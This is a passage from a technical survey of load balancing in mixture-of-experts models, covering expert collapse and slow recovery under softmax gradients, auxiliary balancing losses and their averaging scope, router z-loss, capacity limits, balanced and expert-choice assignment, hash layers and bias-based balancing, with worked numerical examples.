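Kiselev saw this in a small network whose router sent each input to one of two experts. The target function followed one straight line for negative inputs and another for positive ones, and each expert could learn one line. A strong external bias sent nearly every input to the same expert, and the error rose because that expert had to fit both lines. Weak balancing penalties had little effect, but penalties above a certain strength evened out the load and reduced the error. Kiselev concludes that hard selection can create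 dead experts that are practically impossible to bring back, a failure the smooth equation does not cover. *VER* describes a related problem in its robot-control model, in which inactive experts play no significant part in gradient descent once the router has settled, even if their computations would have become useful later.

### How long recovery takes

An expert may also recover extremely slowly even if it keeps a small positive probability and using it more would lower the loss. Xu and colleagues calculated the recovery time for a suppressed expert with a constant advantage, meaning that moving weight to it would always lower the loss at the same rate.

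Let $p$ be the suppressed expert's share in a layer of two, with both experts running, and $\Delta$ its advantage. Gradient descent raises its score at the rate $p(1-p)\Delta$ and lowers the rival's equally fast, so the gap between the scores changes at $2p(1-p)\Delta$. Turning a change in scores into a change in shares brings in the factor $p(1-p)$ again:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta.$$

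Evolutionary theory has a different standard equation for the spread of a better variant. In the replicator equation, as Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, state it, a variant's share changes in proportion to the share itself and to the difference between its payoff $u_i$ and the population average $\bar u$:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(u_i - \bar u).$$

For two variants, the replicator equation becomes $dp/dt = p(1-p)\Delta$, with one factor of $p(1-p)$ where softmax gradient descent has two. Under the replicator equation, a rare variant with an advantage of 1 grows at a rate of nearly 100% per unit of time, whether its share is 1% or 0.1%. Under softmax gradient descent, the signal that would bring back a rare expert weakens as its share shrinks, so an expert with the same advantage grows at about 2% per unit of time at a share of 1% and only 0.2% at a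 share of 0.1%.

Integrating the two equations from a starting share $\varepsilon$ up to a threshold of 5% gives these times for an advantage of 1:

| Starting share | Softmax gradient descent | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42 | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 494 | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 4,996 | 6.3 |

Recovery time grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ under softmax gradient descent but only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ under the replicator equation. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore makes recovery take about ten times as long under softmax gradient descent, but adds a constant 2.3 units of time under the replicator equation. These units depend on the learning rate, so the growth within each column is more informative than a comparison across a row. Under softmax gradient descent, an early lead can be permanent in practice, even if the theory guarantees eventual recovery, because training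 stops first.

Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple game in which a learner had to match an opponent who played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They compared softmax gradient learning with Hedge, an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation, and measured how far each fell short of the best fixed choice. Hedge's shortfall stayed nearly constant however long the game lasted. The gradient learner's shortfall grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, because it had nearly abandoned tails by the time tails became the better choice. Adding an option that always lost made this shortfall grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

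### When a better expert loses ground

A poor option does harm by lowering the average value against which the current leader is compared. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains how this works for a learner that chooses among several options. An option's score changes at a rate equal to its share of the choices multiplied by the difference between its value and the average value. In the paper's example, three options are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the second-best option gets 98% of the choices and the other two get 1% each, the average value is 0.893, which is below 0.9, so the second-best option's score still rises.

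| Option | Value | Share | Score change, softmax gradient | Score change, replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 1% | +0.001 | +0.107 |
| Leader | 0.9 | 98% | +0.007 | +0.007 |
| Worst | 0.1 | 1% | −0.008 | −0.793 |

The leader is only slightly better than average, but its large share makes almost all of that advantage count. The best option's advantage is about fifteen times as large, but only 1% of it counts, so its score rises more slowly than the leader's. Mei and Osband show that, near this state, the best option gains on the leader only if its share is at least four times that of the worst option. Under the replicator equation, it gains from the start. The same arithmetic applies to a mixture layer in which every expert runs, if an expert's value is the amount by which its output would lower the loss.

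An early lead can grow even when the competitors are equally good. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning selects among behaviours that a language model already mixes. They proved that if two behaviours are equally good and better than all the others, softmax gradient training keeps increasing the ratio of the more common one to the less common one. For example, if the two make up 60% and 30% of the mixture and a worthless behaviour makes up the other 10%, the first one's score rises twice as fast as the second's. Softmax gradient training therefore enlarges even a lead won by chance, whereas the replicator equation, the textbook model of natural selection, would leave the ratio unchanged.

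The trap can also work in reverse. For a suppressed expert with share $x$ among any number of experts, Xu and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)^2\Big[\Lambda + x\Big(1+\sum_k w_k^2\Big)\Delta\Big].$$

The $w_k$ are the other experts' shares among themselves, and $\Delta$ is the suppressed expert's advantage over their weighted average. $\Lambda$ depends only on the other experts. It is positive when those with the largest shares tend to be more harmful, and negative when they tend to be more useful, as in the table. A small $x$ shrinks the effect of $\Delta$ but not that of $\Lambda$. If the leader is clearly worse than its other rivals, its score falls quickly, and the suppressed expert recovers in a time that grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. With two experts, the leader has no other rivals, so $\Lambda$ is zero and the slow $1/\varepsilon$ law applies. Leaders that are mediocre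 but better than most other experts are therefore the hardest to displace.

### Experts that learn while they compete

These calculations hold the experts fixed, but real experts improve with training. This improvement can entrench a lead through the feedback loop between load and learning, which Li and colleagues also model. A suppressed expert's advantage therefore need not stay constant or even positive. But learning can also end the competition early by removing the errors that drive the scores apart.

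This is why no expert disappears completely in Xu and colleagues' simplified model, in which every expert runs and the loss is the squared error. The experts' learning shrinks the error at least exponentially fast. Each score changes at a rate of at most a constant times the error, so it moves only a finite distance over all of training. The gaps between scores therefore stay finite, and every expert keeps a positive share.

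Suppose a layer has two experts that output 2 and 1, with shares of 73% and 27%, and the layer's target is 3. If the outputs cannot change, the layer does best by relying entirely on the first expert, so the second expert's share tends to zero. If the outputs learn as fast as the scores, the layer reaches the target before that happens, and the second expert keeps a share of about 15%.

The guarantee is very weak. In this example, the theorem's lower limit on the second expert's share is about one in 90 billion, far below the actual share. Xu and colleagues also show that experts can come arbitrarily close to complete collapse before settling at a positive share, if they are slow enough.

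### A test in a Transformer

To see whether router gradients affect recovery in a real network, Xu and colleagues trained a six-layer Transformer on news articles, with eight experts per layer, top-2 routing and no balancing. After about 30,000 steps, they held down the probability of one expert in each of the four middle layers for 1,024 steps. They then released each expert with an average probability of 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 4%, and counted it as recovered when its average was at least 5% at two consecutive checks, 64 steps apart.

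The researchers trained two copies of the model from each starting point on the same data. One trained normally. In the other, they replaced the router gradients of the suppressed expert and its leading rival with their average for articles on one topic, so those articles could no longer directly push the two experts' router parameters apart. This delayed recovery by 44 steps on average (95% confidence interval 31 to 58) when experts could take any number of tokens. When each expert had a capacity limit and the layer dropped excess tokens, the delay was 59 steps (40 to 81).

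Suppressed experts in the normal copies took about 800 steps on average to recover, counting unrecovered experts as 1,024, so removing the difference delayed recovery by 6 to 7%. The difference helps suppressed experts return, but it accounts for only a modest part of the process. The researchers chose this way of averaging recovery times after the experiment, although recovery was also slower at all three other thresholds they tried.

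| Starting probability | Recovered within 1,024 steps, no token dropping | Recovered within 1,024 steps, capacity limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% | 13% |
| 1% | 23% | 22% |
| 2% | 58% | 47% |
| 4% | 86% | 81% |

The figures, all from normally trained copies, fit the prediction that more suppressed experts take longer to recover, but they cannot confirm the $1/\varepsilon$ law. Most experts that started at 1% or below had not recovered when observation ended, and almost any gradual process would take longer from a lower start. Training also used AdamW, which may offset some of the slowdown the theory predicts for plain gradient descent.

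In a separate run, the suppressed experts recovered after release in 24 of 32 cases without token dropping and in 29 of 32 with capacity limits. None recovered while the suppression continued. These experts had trained for 30,000 steps before suppression, so they had already learned something useful, unlike an expert that the router has never selected.

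## How do penalties in the training objective spread the load?

The most common way to break the feedback loop between load and training is to add a balancing loss to the training objective, so that gradient descent minimises

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{balance}}.$$

The second term grows as the load becomes uneven. Token counts, however, have no useful gradient. In the earlier example layer, where the four scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, raising the third expert's score from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change which two experts run. The third expert's count stays at zero until its score passes 1, and then jumps to one. A balancing loss therefore needs a smooth substitute for the count.

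### Importance and load

Shazeer and colleagues used two penalties. The first is based on each expert's importance, which is the sum of its gate weights over a batch. The penalty is the squared coefficient of variation of the importances, multiplied by a hand-tuned scaling factor. It has a gradient because gate weights change smoothly with the router's scores. But the softmax in this design covers only the selected experts, so the penalty can shift weight away from an overused expert but cannot directly raise the score of one that the router didn't select. Experts with equal importance can also receive different numbers of examples.

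The second penalty estimates the counts themselves, with the help of random noise that the router adds to each score before choosing. Take one token, keep the noise on the other experts fixed and draw new noise for expert $i$. Its chance of reaching the top $k$ is

$$P(x,i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{h_i - t_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where $t_i$ is the $k$-th highest noisy score among the other experts, $\sigma_i$ is the size of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, the third expert has to beat a score of 1. With $\sigma_i = 1$ its chance is 31%, and raising its score by 0.1 lifts the chance to 34%. Adding up these chances over a batch gives a smooth estimate of the load, and the penalty is again a squared coefficient of variation. It has a gradient even for experts that fall just short of selection.

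Because both penalties take time to work, the researchers also set the router's parameters to zero at the start, so that noise alone determined its first choices. They then trained a language model with 256 experts, four of them active per input, using different penalty weights.

| Importance weight | Load weight | Perplexity | CV of load | Busiest-to-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 3.01 | 17.80 |
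| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 0.17 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 0.04 | 1.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 0.11 | 1.37 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 0.02 | 1.07 |

Without penalties, the busiest expert in this model processed about 28% of the inputs, compared with 1.6% for an average expert. Adding either penalty lowered perplexity by about a tenth. Perplexity was then practically the same whether the busiest expert processed 47% more inputs than the average or 7% more, so the extra evenness mainly helps the hardware.

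### The form in common use

Later models replaced the two penalties with one. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of all places that go to expert $i$, so that the $f_i$ add up to one. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *GShard*, set out to minimise the mean square of these fractions. This is the 2017 load penalty in another form, because

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^2 = 1 + \mathrm{CV}^2.$$

The fractions come from counts and have no gradient, so Lepikhin and colleagues replaced one of the two factors in each square with $P_i$, the average softmax share that the router gives expert $i$. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, wrote the result in the form that is now common:

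$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i, \qquad P_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{x} p_i(x).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Under perfect balance, each product is $1/N^2$ and the sum is $1/N$, so multiplying the sum by $N$ keeps the balanced penalty at $\alpha$ for any number of experts.

Suppose four experts have $f = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ and $P = (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15)$. The product $f_i P_i$ is 0.385 for the first expert and 0.015 for each of the other three, for a sum of 0.43. Multiplying by the number of experts gives 1.72, compared with 1 for perfect balance.

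A low loss doesn't guarantee an even load, because $f$ and $P$ can differ. Suppose the router gives all four experts almost equal shares on 70% of the tokens, with expert 1 barely ahead each time. On the other 30%, expert 1 gets no share and the other three experts split the tokens evenly. The load is still $(0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, but $P$ is now $(0.175, 0.275, 0.275, 0.275)$ and the loss is 0.82, lower than for perfect balance. The loss works as a training signal because of its gradient.

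### Which scores the loss changes

As *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) points out, the gradient flows through $P_i$ alone, while $f_i$ serves as a fixed weight at each step. Each unit of average share given to expert $i$ adds $\alpha N f_i$ to the loss. In the first example, share given to expert 1 costs seven times as much as share given to any other expert. The softmax ties the shares together, so the chain rule gives, for expert $j$'s score on token $x$,

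$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{balance}}}{\partial h_j(x)} = \frac{\alpha N}{T}\,p_j(x)\Big(f_j - \sum_{i} f_i\,p_i(x)\Big).$$

The bracket is expert $j$'s load minus the average load across experts, where the average is weighted by the token's shares. It is largest for the busiest expert. For a token whose shares equal the averages above, the weighted average load is 0.43. Without the common factor $\alpha N/T$, the gradient is +0.149 for expert 1 and −0.050 for each of the others. A gradient descent step therefore lowers expert 1's score and raises each of the others by a third as much.

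Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, show that this is a straight-through estimate for the squared load error, $\tfrac12\sum_i (f_i - 1/N)^2$. The real load determines the error, and the softmax shares supply the slope that the load lacks. The loss therefore still pushes in the right direction in the example with the value of 0.82. On the 70% of tokens where expert 1 is barely ahead, its bracket is 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, so its score falls.

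The penalty's gradient also depends on how evenly the router splits its probability among experts. With the loads above, the gradient for expert 1 on a token is proportional to $0.6\,p_1(1-p_1)$, which is 0.15 when $p_1$ is 50% but only 0.017 when it is 97%. Tokens with nearly even probabilities therefore change experts first, while tokens with a strongly favored expert mostly keep it. But if the router already gives one expert almost all the probability on nearly every token, the penalty corrects the imbalance slowly, for the same reason that a suppressed expert recovers slowly under softmax gradient descent.

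Neitemeier and colleagues removed this dependence by adding each expert's relative load error directly to the gradient of its score, by the same amount for every token. They tested this on a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, which also used a bias to balance the load over the whole batch. Within the small batches that each device processes, MaxVio in the worst layer was 5.38 with the bias alone, 4.30 with the $f \cdot P$ loss added and 3.52 with the direct correction. Each figure comes from a single run. In the last two runs, they bounded the size of the correction because the unbounded versions made the model's attention scores grow out of control.

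### Does it help to reach every expert?

An expert's softmax share is never exactly zero, so the loss changes every expert's score on every token, even for experts that did not run. This seems valuable because an expert that receives no tokens may get no other gradient. Ahrac and colleagues found that changing every expert's score also makes the router vectors more alike.

In *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro (2026) tested routers that replace softmax with functions that can return exact zeros, such as sparsemax and 1.5-entmax. An expert whose share is zero for a token gets no balancing gradient from that token, and in the first round of experiments the sparsemax router had the least even load. To see whether the missing gradients were responsible, they retrained two models with 300 million parameters and 26 experts per layer.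 They kept the sparse function for routing but computed the balancing loss from softmax shares, which give every expert a gradient.

| Routing function | CV of load, loss uses the same function | CV of load, loss uses softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-entmax | 0.400 | 0.485 |
| Sparsemax | 0.434 | 0.643 |

The load became less even in both cases. Each configuration was trained once, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result counts against the simple explanation that sparsemax's load is uneven because some experts receive no gradient.

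The gradient formula may explain this. These routers learned scores that lie close together, so softmax gives each of the 26 experts a share of roughly 4%, and the factor $p_j(x)$ shrinks the gradient on every expert's score accordingly. The sparsemax gradient has no such factor. It acts at full strength on the few experts with a positive share, which are also the ones whose selection a small change in score can alter. Replacing sparsemax with softmax would then have weakened the gradient on those few experts and spread it across all 26.

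### How strong the penalty should be

Fedus and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 down to 0.00001 in powers of ten and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the training loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) used 0.001 in models with up to 10.3 billion parameters.

These small coefficients still affect the load because the balancing loss lowers an overloaded expert's score on every token, while pushes from the prediction task differ in sign from token to token and partly cancel. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the balancing push on expert 1 in the worked example is 0.01 × 4 × 0.149, or about 0.006 per token, whereas the prediction error in the earlier two-expert example pushed a score by 0.25. The load settles where the two kinds of push offset each other on average, so a small $\alpha$ leaves the load uneven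 where unevenness helps the predictions a great deal.

A larger $\alpha$ allows less imbalance between experts but can hurt training. Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov (2026) note in *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* that balancing gradients can oppose the task's gradients and so slow training or limit the model's final quality. The best $\alpha$ may also change during training because, as *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) observes, the terms of the objective change in size at different rates.

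Neitemeier and colleagues varied the strength of their direct correction in models trained on 500 billion tokens. Local MaxVio fell steadily, from 5.14 without the correction to 3.54 at the strongest setting. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 48.3% without the correction, 50.5% at the weakest of three settings and 48.0% at the strongest. Each setting was run only once, so the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that more local balance improves the model.

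### Over which tokens the load is averaged

The formula doesn't specify which tokens $f_i$ covers, and this choice can matter more than $\alpha$. Suppose a batch contains one sequence of computer code and one of prose, and the router splits the code evenly between experts 1 and 2 and the prose evenly between experts 3 and 4, assigning probability 1 to each choice. Over both sequences together, each expert has a quarter of the load and $N\sum_i f_iP_i$ is 1, its balanced value. Within either sequence, two experts have half the load each and the other two have none, so the value is 2 and the same routing counts as badly unbalanced.

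Large training runs split each batch across many devices, and a device works through its part in micro-batches of a few sequences. Common training software computes the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, a paper led by Alibaba's Qwen team, argued that this pushes the router to spread even a specialised text over all the experts. Their alternative averages the load over the global batch, meaning all the tokens behind one update of the parameters. If $\bar f_i$ is the global load, $P_i^j$ the average share in micro-batch $j$ and $M$ the number of micro-batches, then

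$$N\sum_i \bar f_i \bar P_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(N\sum_i \bar f_i\,P_i^{\,j}\Big).$$

Devices therefore need to exchange only the load counts, one number per expert in each layer, and can keep their shares local. If the hardware can't process the whole batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts across micro-batches and resets after each update.

The table compares local and wider averaging in three models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

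| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences averaged over | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6 |
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.3 |

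Weakening the local penalty did not produce the same gain. In the smallest model, cutting $\alpha$ from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and a further cut to 0.001 raised it slightly.

A larger group also gives a less noisy estimate of the load, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, Qiu and colleagues computed the load from a random sample the size of a micro-batch, drawn from the whole global batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with full global averaging, so the gain came from the variety of the texts rather than their number. Global balancing also changed how the experts divided the work. Under local balancing, no expert handled more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, whereas under global balancing many experts exceeded 20% in mathematics.

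Changing the scope partway through training recovered only part of the benefit. The researchers trained the smallest model on 400 billion tokens over 100,000 steps and switched the scope from 2 sequences to 512 at different points.

| Scope of averaging | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 sequences throughout | 7.383 |
| Switch to 512 at step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| Switch to 512 at step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| Switch to 512 at step 10,000 | 7.283 |
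| 512 sequences throughout | 7.199 |

Even switching a tenth of the way through the run gave only about half of the improvement. This fits the evidence that routers settle early, and means a balancing loss affects which assignments form as well as how even they are.

Global averaging can slow training because local batches can stay uneven. When Neitemeier and colleagues used only the bias correction, their model's MaxVio was 0.74 over the global batch but 5.38 within local batches. In Qiu and colleagues' 43-billion-parameter model, global averaging made each training step 5.8% slower, mostly because some devices had to wait for others. Adding a local penalty with 1% of the global penalty's weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6% and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

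Designers have since combined scopes in different ways. *EMO* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models use the global form, and found that form essential for stable training in a model that constrains routing document by document. According to Li, the largest Qwen3 model has no shared expert and relies on global balancing to let widely useful abilities form among the routed experts. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) describes a recipe that balances load mostly with a bias and uses a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, only for imbalance within single sequences.

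### A penalty on the size of scores

Many recipes include a further penalty, the router z-loss, which has a different purpose. Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, introduced it to keep router scores small:

$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{x}\Big(\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j(x)}\Big)^2.$$

Large scores are a problem because computers store them with limited precision. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring values between 128 and 256 are 1 apart. Rounding can shift a score by 0.5, which changes its exponential by up to 65%.

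The softmax cannot prevent this drift, since adding 10 to every score leaves all the shares unchanged. It does add 10 to the logarithm in the z-loss. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, derives the gradient for a single token. With $\lambda$ as the coefficient and $Z$ as the sum of the exponentials, it is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_j}\,\lambda(\log Z)^2 = 2\lambda\,(\log Z)\,p_j.$$

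When $\log Z$ is positive, the z-loss lowers every score, and it lowers the highest score most. The z-loss does not include the load $f_j$, so it does not measure routing collapse. If the four scores on every token are the logarithms of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, their exponentials add up to 1 and the z-loss is zero, even though expert 1 scores highest on every token.

Zoph and colleagues trained a 32-expert model that was prone to sudden failures in which the loss shot up. Four of six runs were stable without the z-loss, and all three were stable with it, at slightly better quality. Three runs are weak evidence, because all three would have been stable about 30% of the time even at the baseline's failure rate. In a later comparison in *OLMoE*, the z-loss with a coefficient of 0.001 also reduced spikes in the training loss and improved the model's results, but slowed training by about 2%.

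## How do quotas, biases and assignment rules spread the load?

A balancing loss evens out the load indirectly, by changing the router's parameters. Designers can also change the rule that assigns tokens to experts, without changing the training objective.

Eigen and colleagues did this in their small digit and speech networks. They kept a running total $G_i$ of the gate weights that each expert had received since training began, and compared it with the average total $\bar G$. An expert that was too far ahead got no weight on the current example:

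$$g_i(x_t) = 0 \quad\text{if}\quad G_i(t) - \bar G(t) > m.$$

The network then scaled up the other gate weights so that they again summed to one.

Suppose a layer has four experts and a margin $m$ of 30, and one expert would otherwise take all the weight on every example. Each example adds 1 to that expert's total and 0.25 to the average, so its lead over the average grows by 0.75 and passes the margin on the 41st example. Each example it then misses shrinks the lead by 0.25. After that, it gets one example in four, which is an equal share. The margin therefore limits the size of an early lead but doesn't affect the long-run share.

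The researchers then lifted the rule and trained the network further. The first layer's experts ended up dividing images of randomly shifted digits by position, and the second layer's experts divided them by digit. This suggests that a temporary limit can be enough if the experts have become different by the time it ends.

### Capacity limits

Sparse layers often apply a quota within each batch. With $T$ tokens, $N$ experts and $k$ experts per token, an expert's capacity is

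$$C = c\,\frac{kT}{N}$$

where the capacity factor $c$ sets how much room there is above an equal share. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives the limited memory of the chips as the reason for a hard cap, since a balancing loss only encourages evenness.

With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and top-1 routing, an equal share is 128 tokens per expert. A capacity factor of 1.25 sets each expert's limit at 160. If the router assigns 600 tokens to one expert, that expert processes 160 of them and the other 440 exceed its capacity.

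The 440 tokens usually skip the layer. A Transformer adds each layer's output to the token's vector, so a token without an expert reaches the next layer with its vector unchanged and can still be assigned an expert there.

The cap protects the hardware, but it doesn't give the other experts more work. In the example they share the remaining 424 tokens, about 61 each, with or without a cap. With the cap, more than half of the layer's 1,280 places stay empty while 440 tokens go without an expert. The cap may slow the leader's training, but in Xu and colleagues' recovery test, suppressed experts returned about as often with a capacity limit as without one.

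Even the effect on the leader depends on how training treats the dropped tokens. In *Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts*, Kool, Maddison and Mnih (2021) dropped excess tokens at random and gave the remaining ones more weight to compensate. In the example, each of the 160 remaining tokens would count 600/160 = 3.75 times. On average, the expert then learns as if it had processed all 600 tokens, so the cap no longer limits its learning.

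One test of the correction used a problem whose best solution is uneven. Two experts, each able to learn one straight line, had to fit a function made of two lines, one of which covered three quarters of the data. Each expert could process at most half of each batch. With the correction, training succeeded over the same range of settings as training without a cap. Uncorrected dropping and balanced assignment succeeded only when the router chose experts more randomly. The task is tiny, but it illustrates the danger of assuming that a quota set to suit the hardware is also the right way to divide work between experts.

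Dropping tokens also creates a mismatch between training and later use, because different batches may cause different tokens to be dropped. Li describes newer software, such as MegaBlocks, that removes the need to drop tokens by processing groups of any size efficiently. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that dropped no tokens because other methods kept the load even enough.

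### Four tokens under different rules

The remaining rules are easier to compare on a small batch of four tokens routed between two experts. The router picks one expert per token, so an equal share is two tokens per expert. All four tokens score higher with expert 1 than with expert 2.

| Token | Score with expert 1 | Score with expert 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
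| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The next table shows who processes what if the tokens arrive in alphabetical order.

| Rule | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | No expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-1 | A, B, C, D | none | none |
| Capacity of two | A, B | none | C, D |
| Balanced assignment | A, C | B, D | none |
| Expert choice | A, B | B, D | C |

Balanced assignment chooses experts for the whole batch together. Let $s_i(x)$ be token $x$'s score with expert $i$, and let $z_i(x)$ be one if the expert processes the token and zero otherwise. The rule looks for the assignment that solves

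$$\max_z \sum_{x}\sum_{i} s_i(x)\,z_i(x) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i z_i(x) = k \;\text{ and }\; \sum_x z_i(x) = \frac{kT}{N}.$$

The first condition gives every token $k$ experts, and the second gives every expert the same load. In the example, two tokens have to leave expert 1. Moving D lowers the total score by 0.1 and moving B lowers it by 0.2, so those two move and the total falls from 3.0 to 2.7.

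Lewis and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as BASE layers. As Han and Zhong (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, BASE layers solve the problem approximately, with an auction that stops early. The auction subtracts an amount from every token's score for a popular expert, and increases that amount until enough tokens score higher with other experts. Here, subtracting any amount between 0.2 and 0.4 from the scores for expert 1 moves B and D and leaves A and C in place.

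Han and Zhong advise against running such a procedure for every layer and batch, because the rest of the network has to wait for it. In *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Sun (2025) found the added time manageable in two small models, using between 2 and 14 rounds of adjustment at each routing step. In the model with 64 experts, MaxVio never exceeded 0.19 with 14 rounds, but peaked at 2.71 with bias balancing, which needs less computation and adjusts its corrections only once per batch. Training was also faster overall with Sun's method. But each model trained on a single graphics card, so the test didn't include the overhead of coordinating adjustments across many devices.

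### Why expert choice leaks the future

Expert-choice routing, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, reverses the selection so that each expert takes a fixed number of tokens, the ones with the highest scores for that expert. This guarantees an even load, but the number of experts per token varies. In the example, both experts take B and neither takes C.

Expert choice is a problem for models that generate text from left to right, because it lets later tokens influence the prediction of earlier ones. If C's score with expert 1 were 0.85 instead of 0.7, C would displace B. Whether B gets expert 1 therefore carries information about C, the token that the model has to predict at B's position.

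Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the assignments can carry. With $R = k/N$, the maximum per token and layer is more than

$$k\log_2\frac{1-R}{R}\ \text{bits}.$$

For 16 experts and an average of two per token, this is about 5.6 bits per layer, or 50 bits over nine layers. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15 bits.

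A model with 2 billion parameters exploited the leak from later tokens. When experts chose from groups of 512 tokens, a quarter of a text sequence, its loss was about 10% lower than normal. Shuffling the tokens before forming the groups removed the drop. The lower loss did not make the model better at writing, because later tokens don't exist yet when it generates text.

Balanced assignment has the same weakness, because a token's expert depends on the rest of the batch. Sun's method computes its prices from the tokens it is about to route, including later ones in the same text, so its perplexity is harder to compare with that of other methods. Li cites this reliance on whole batches as one reason neither approach replaced top-$k$ routing in large language models.

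### Fixed and random assignment

Hash layers avoid routing competition because a fixed function assigns each vocabulary entry to the same experts throughout training. The word "bank" therefore goes to the same experts in a text about rivers as in one about money, although the vector they process can still reflect the context.

A fixed assignment of tokens to experts can still load the experts unevenly, because some tokens are much more common than others. With 6 of 384 experts per token, the average expert processes 1.6% of all tokens. If a single token makes up 4% of the text, each of its six experts carries at least 2.5 times the average load. Choosing experts at random for every occurrence would even out the load, but every expert would then receive the same mix of text, so little would drive them to become different from each other.

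Kool and colleagues cite earlier evidence that hashing sometimes beats learned routing, and conclude that router training has room for improvement. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the dense blocks at the start of the previous model with hash layers. DeepSeek trained the new model with Muon, an alternative to AdamW. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) reports the effect its title describes, which may be one reason to hash the early layers, though this connection is a guess.

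### Bias balancing

Wang and colleagues wanted the effect of prices without solving an assignment problem or using information from later tokens. They gave each expert a bias $b_i$, which starts at zero. The router selects the $k$ experts with the highest values of $s_i(x) + b_i$. After each batch, the training software counts the tokens $n_i$ that each expert received and updates the bias:

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar n - n_i).$$

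The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Each underloaded expert's bias therefore rises by $u$ and each overloaded expert's bias falls by $u$, however large the imbalance. The new biases apply only to the next batch, so a text's later tokens can't affect its routing.

The table follows the rule on the four-token example with $u = 0.04$, assuming that every batch has the same scores.

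| Batch | Bias of expert 1 | Bias of expert 2 | Load of expert 1 | Load of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.12 | +0.12 | 2 | 2 |

D moves in the third batch and B in the fourth, which gives the same result as balanced assignment. The biases then stop changing.

The bias affects selection but not the gate weight. In the fourth batch, token B has biased values of 0.68 for expert 1 and 0.72 for expert 2, so expert 2 processes it. The layer multiplies expert 2's output by the original score of 0.6, not by 0.72. The bias adds no gradient of its own, so it doesn't train the router to balance the load.

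The router still learns from the changed assignments. Token B now trains expert 2 and that expert's router vector. If expert 2 becomes useful for tokens like B, its scores rise and it needs a smaller bias to be selected. If it doesn't, the bias keeps routing tokens to it.

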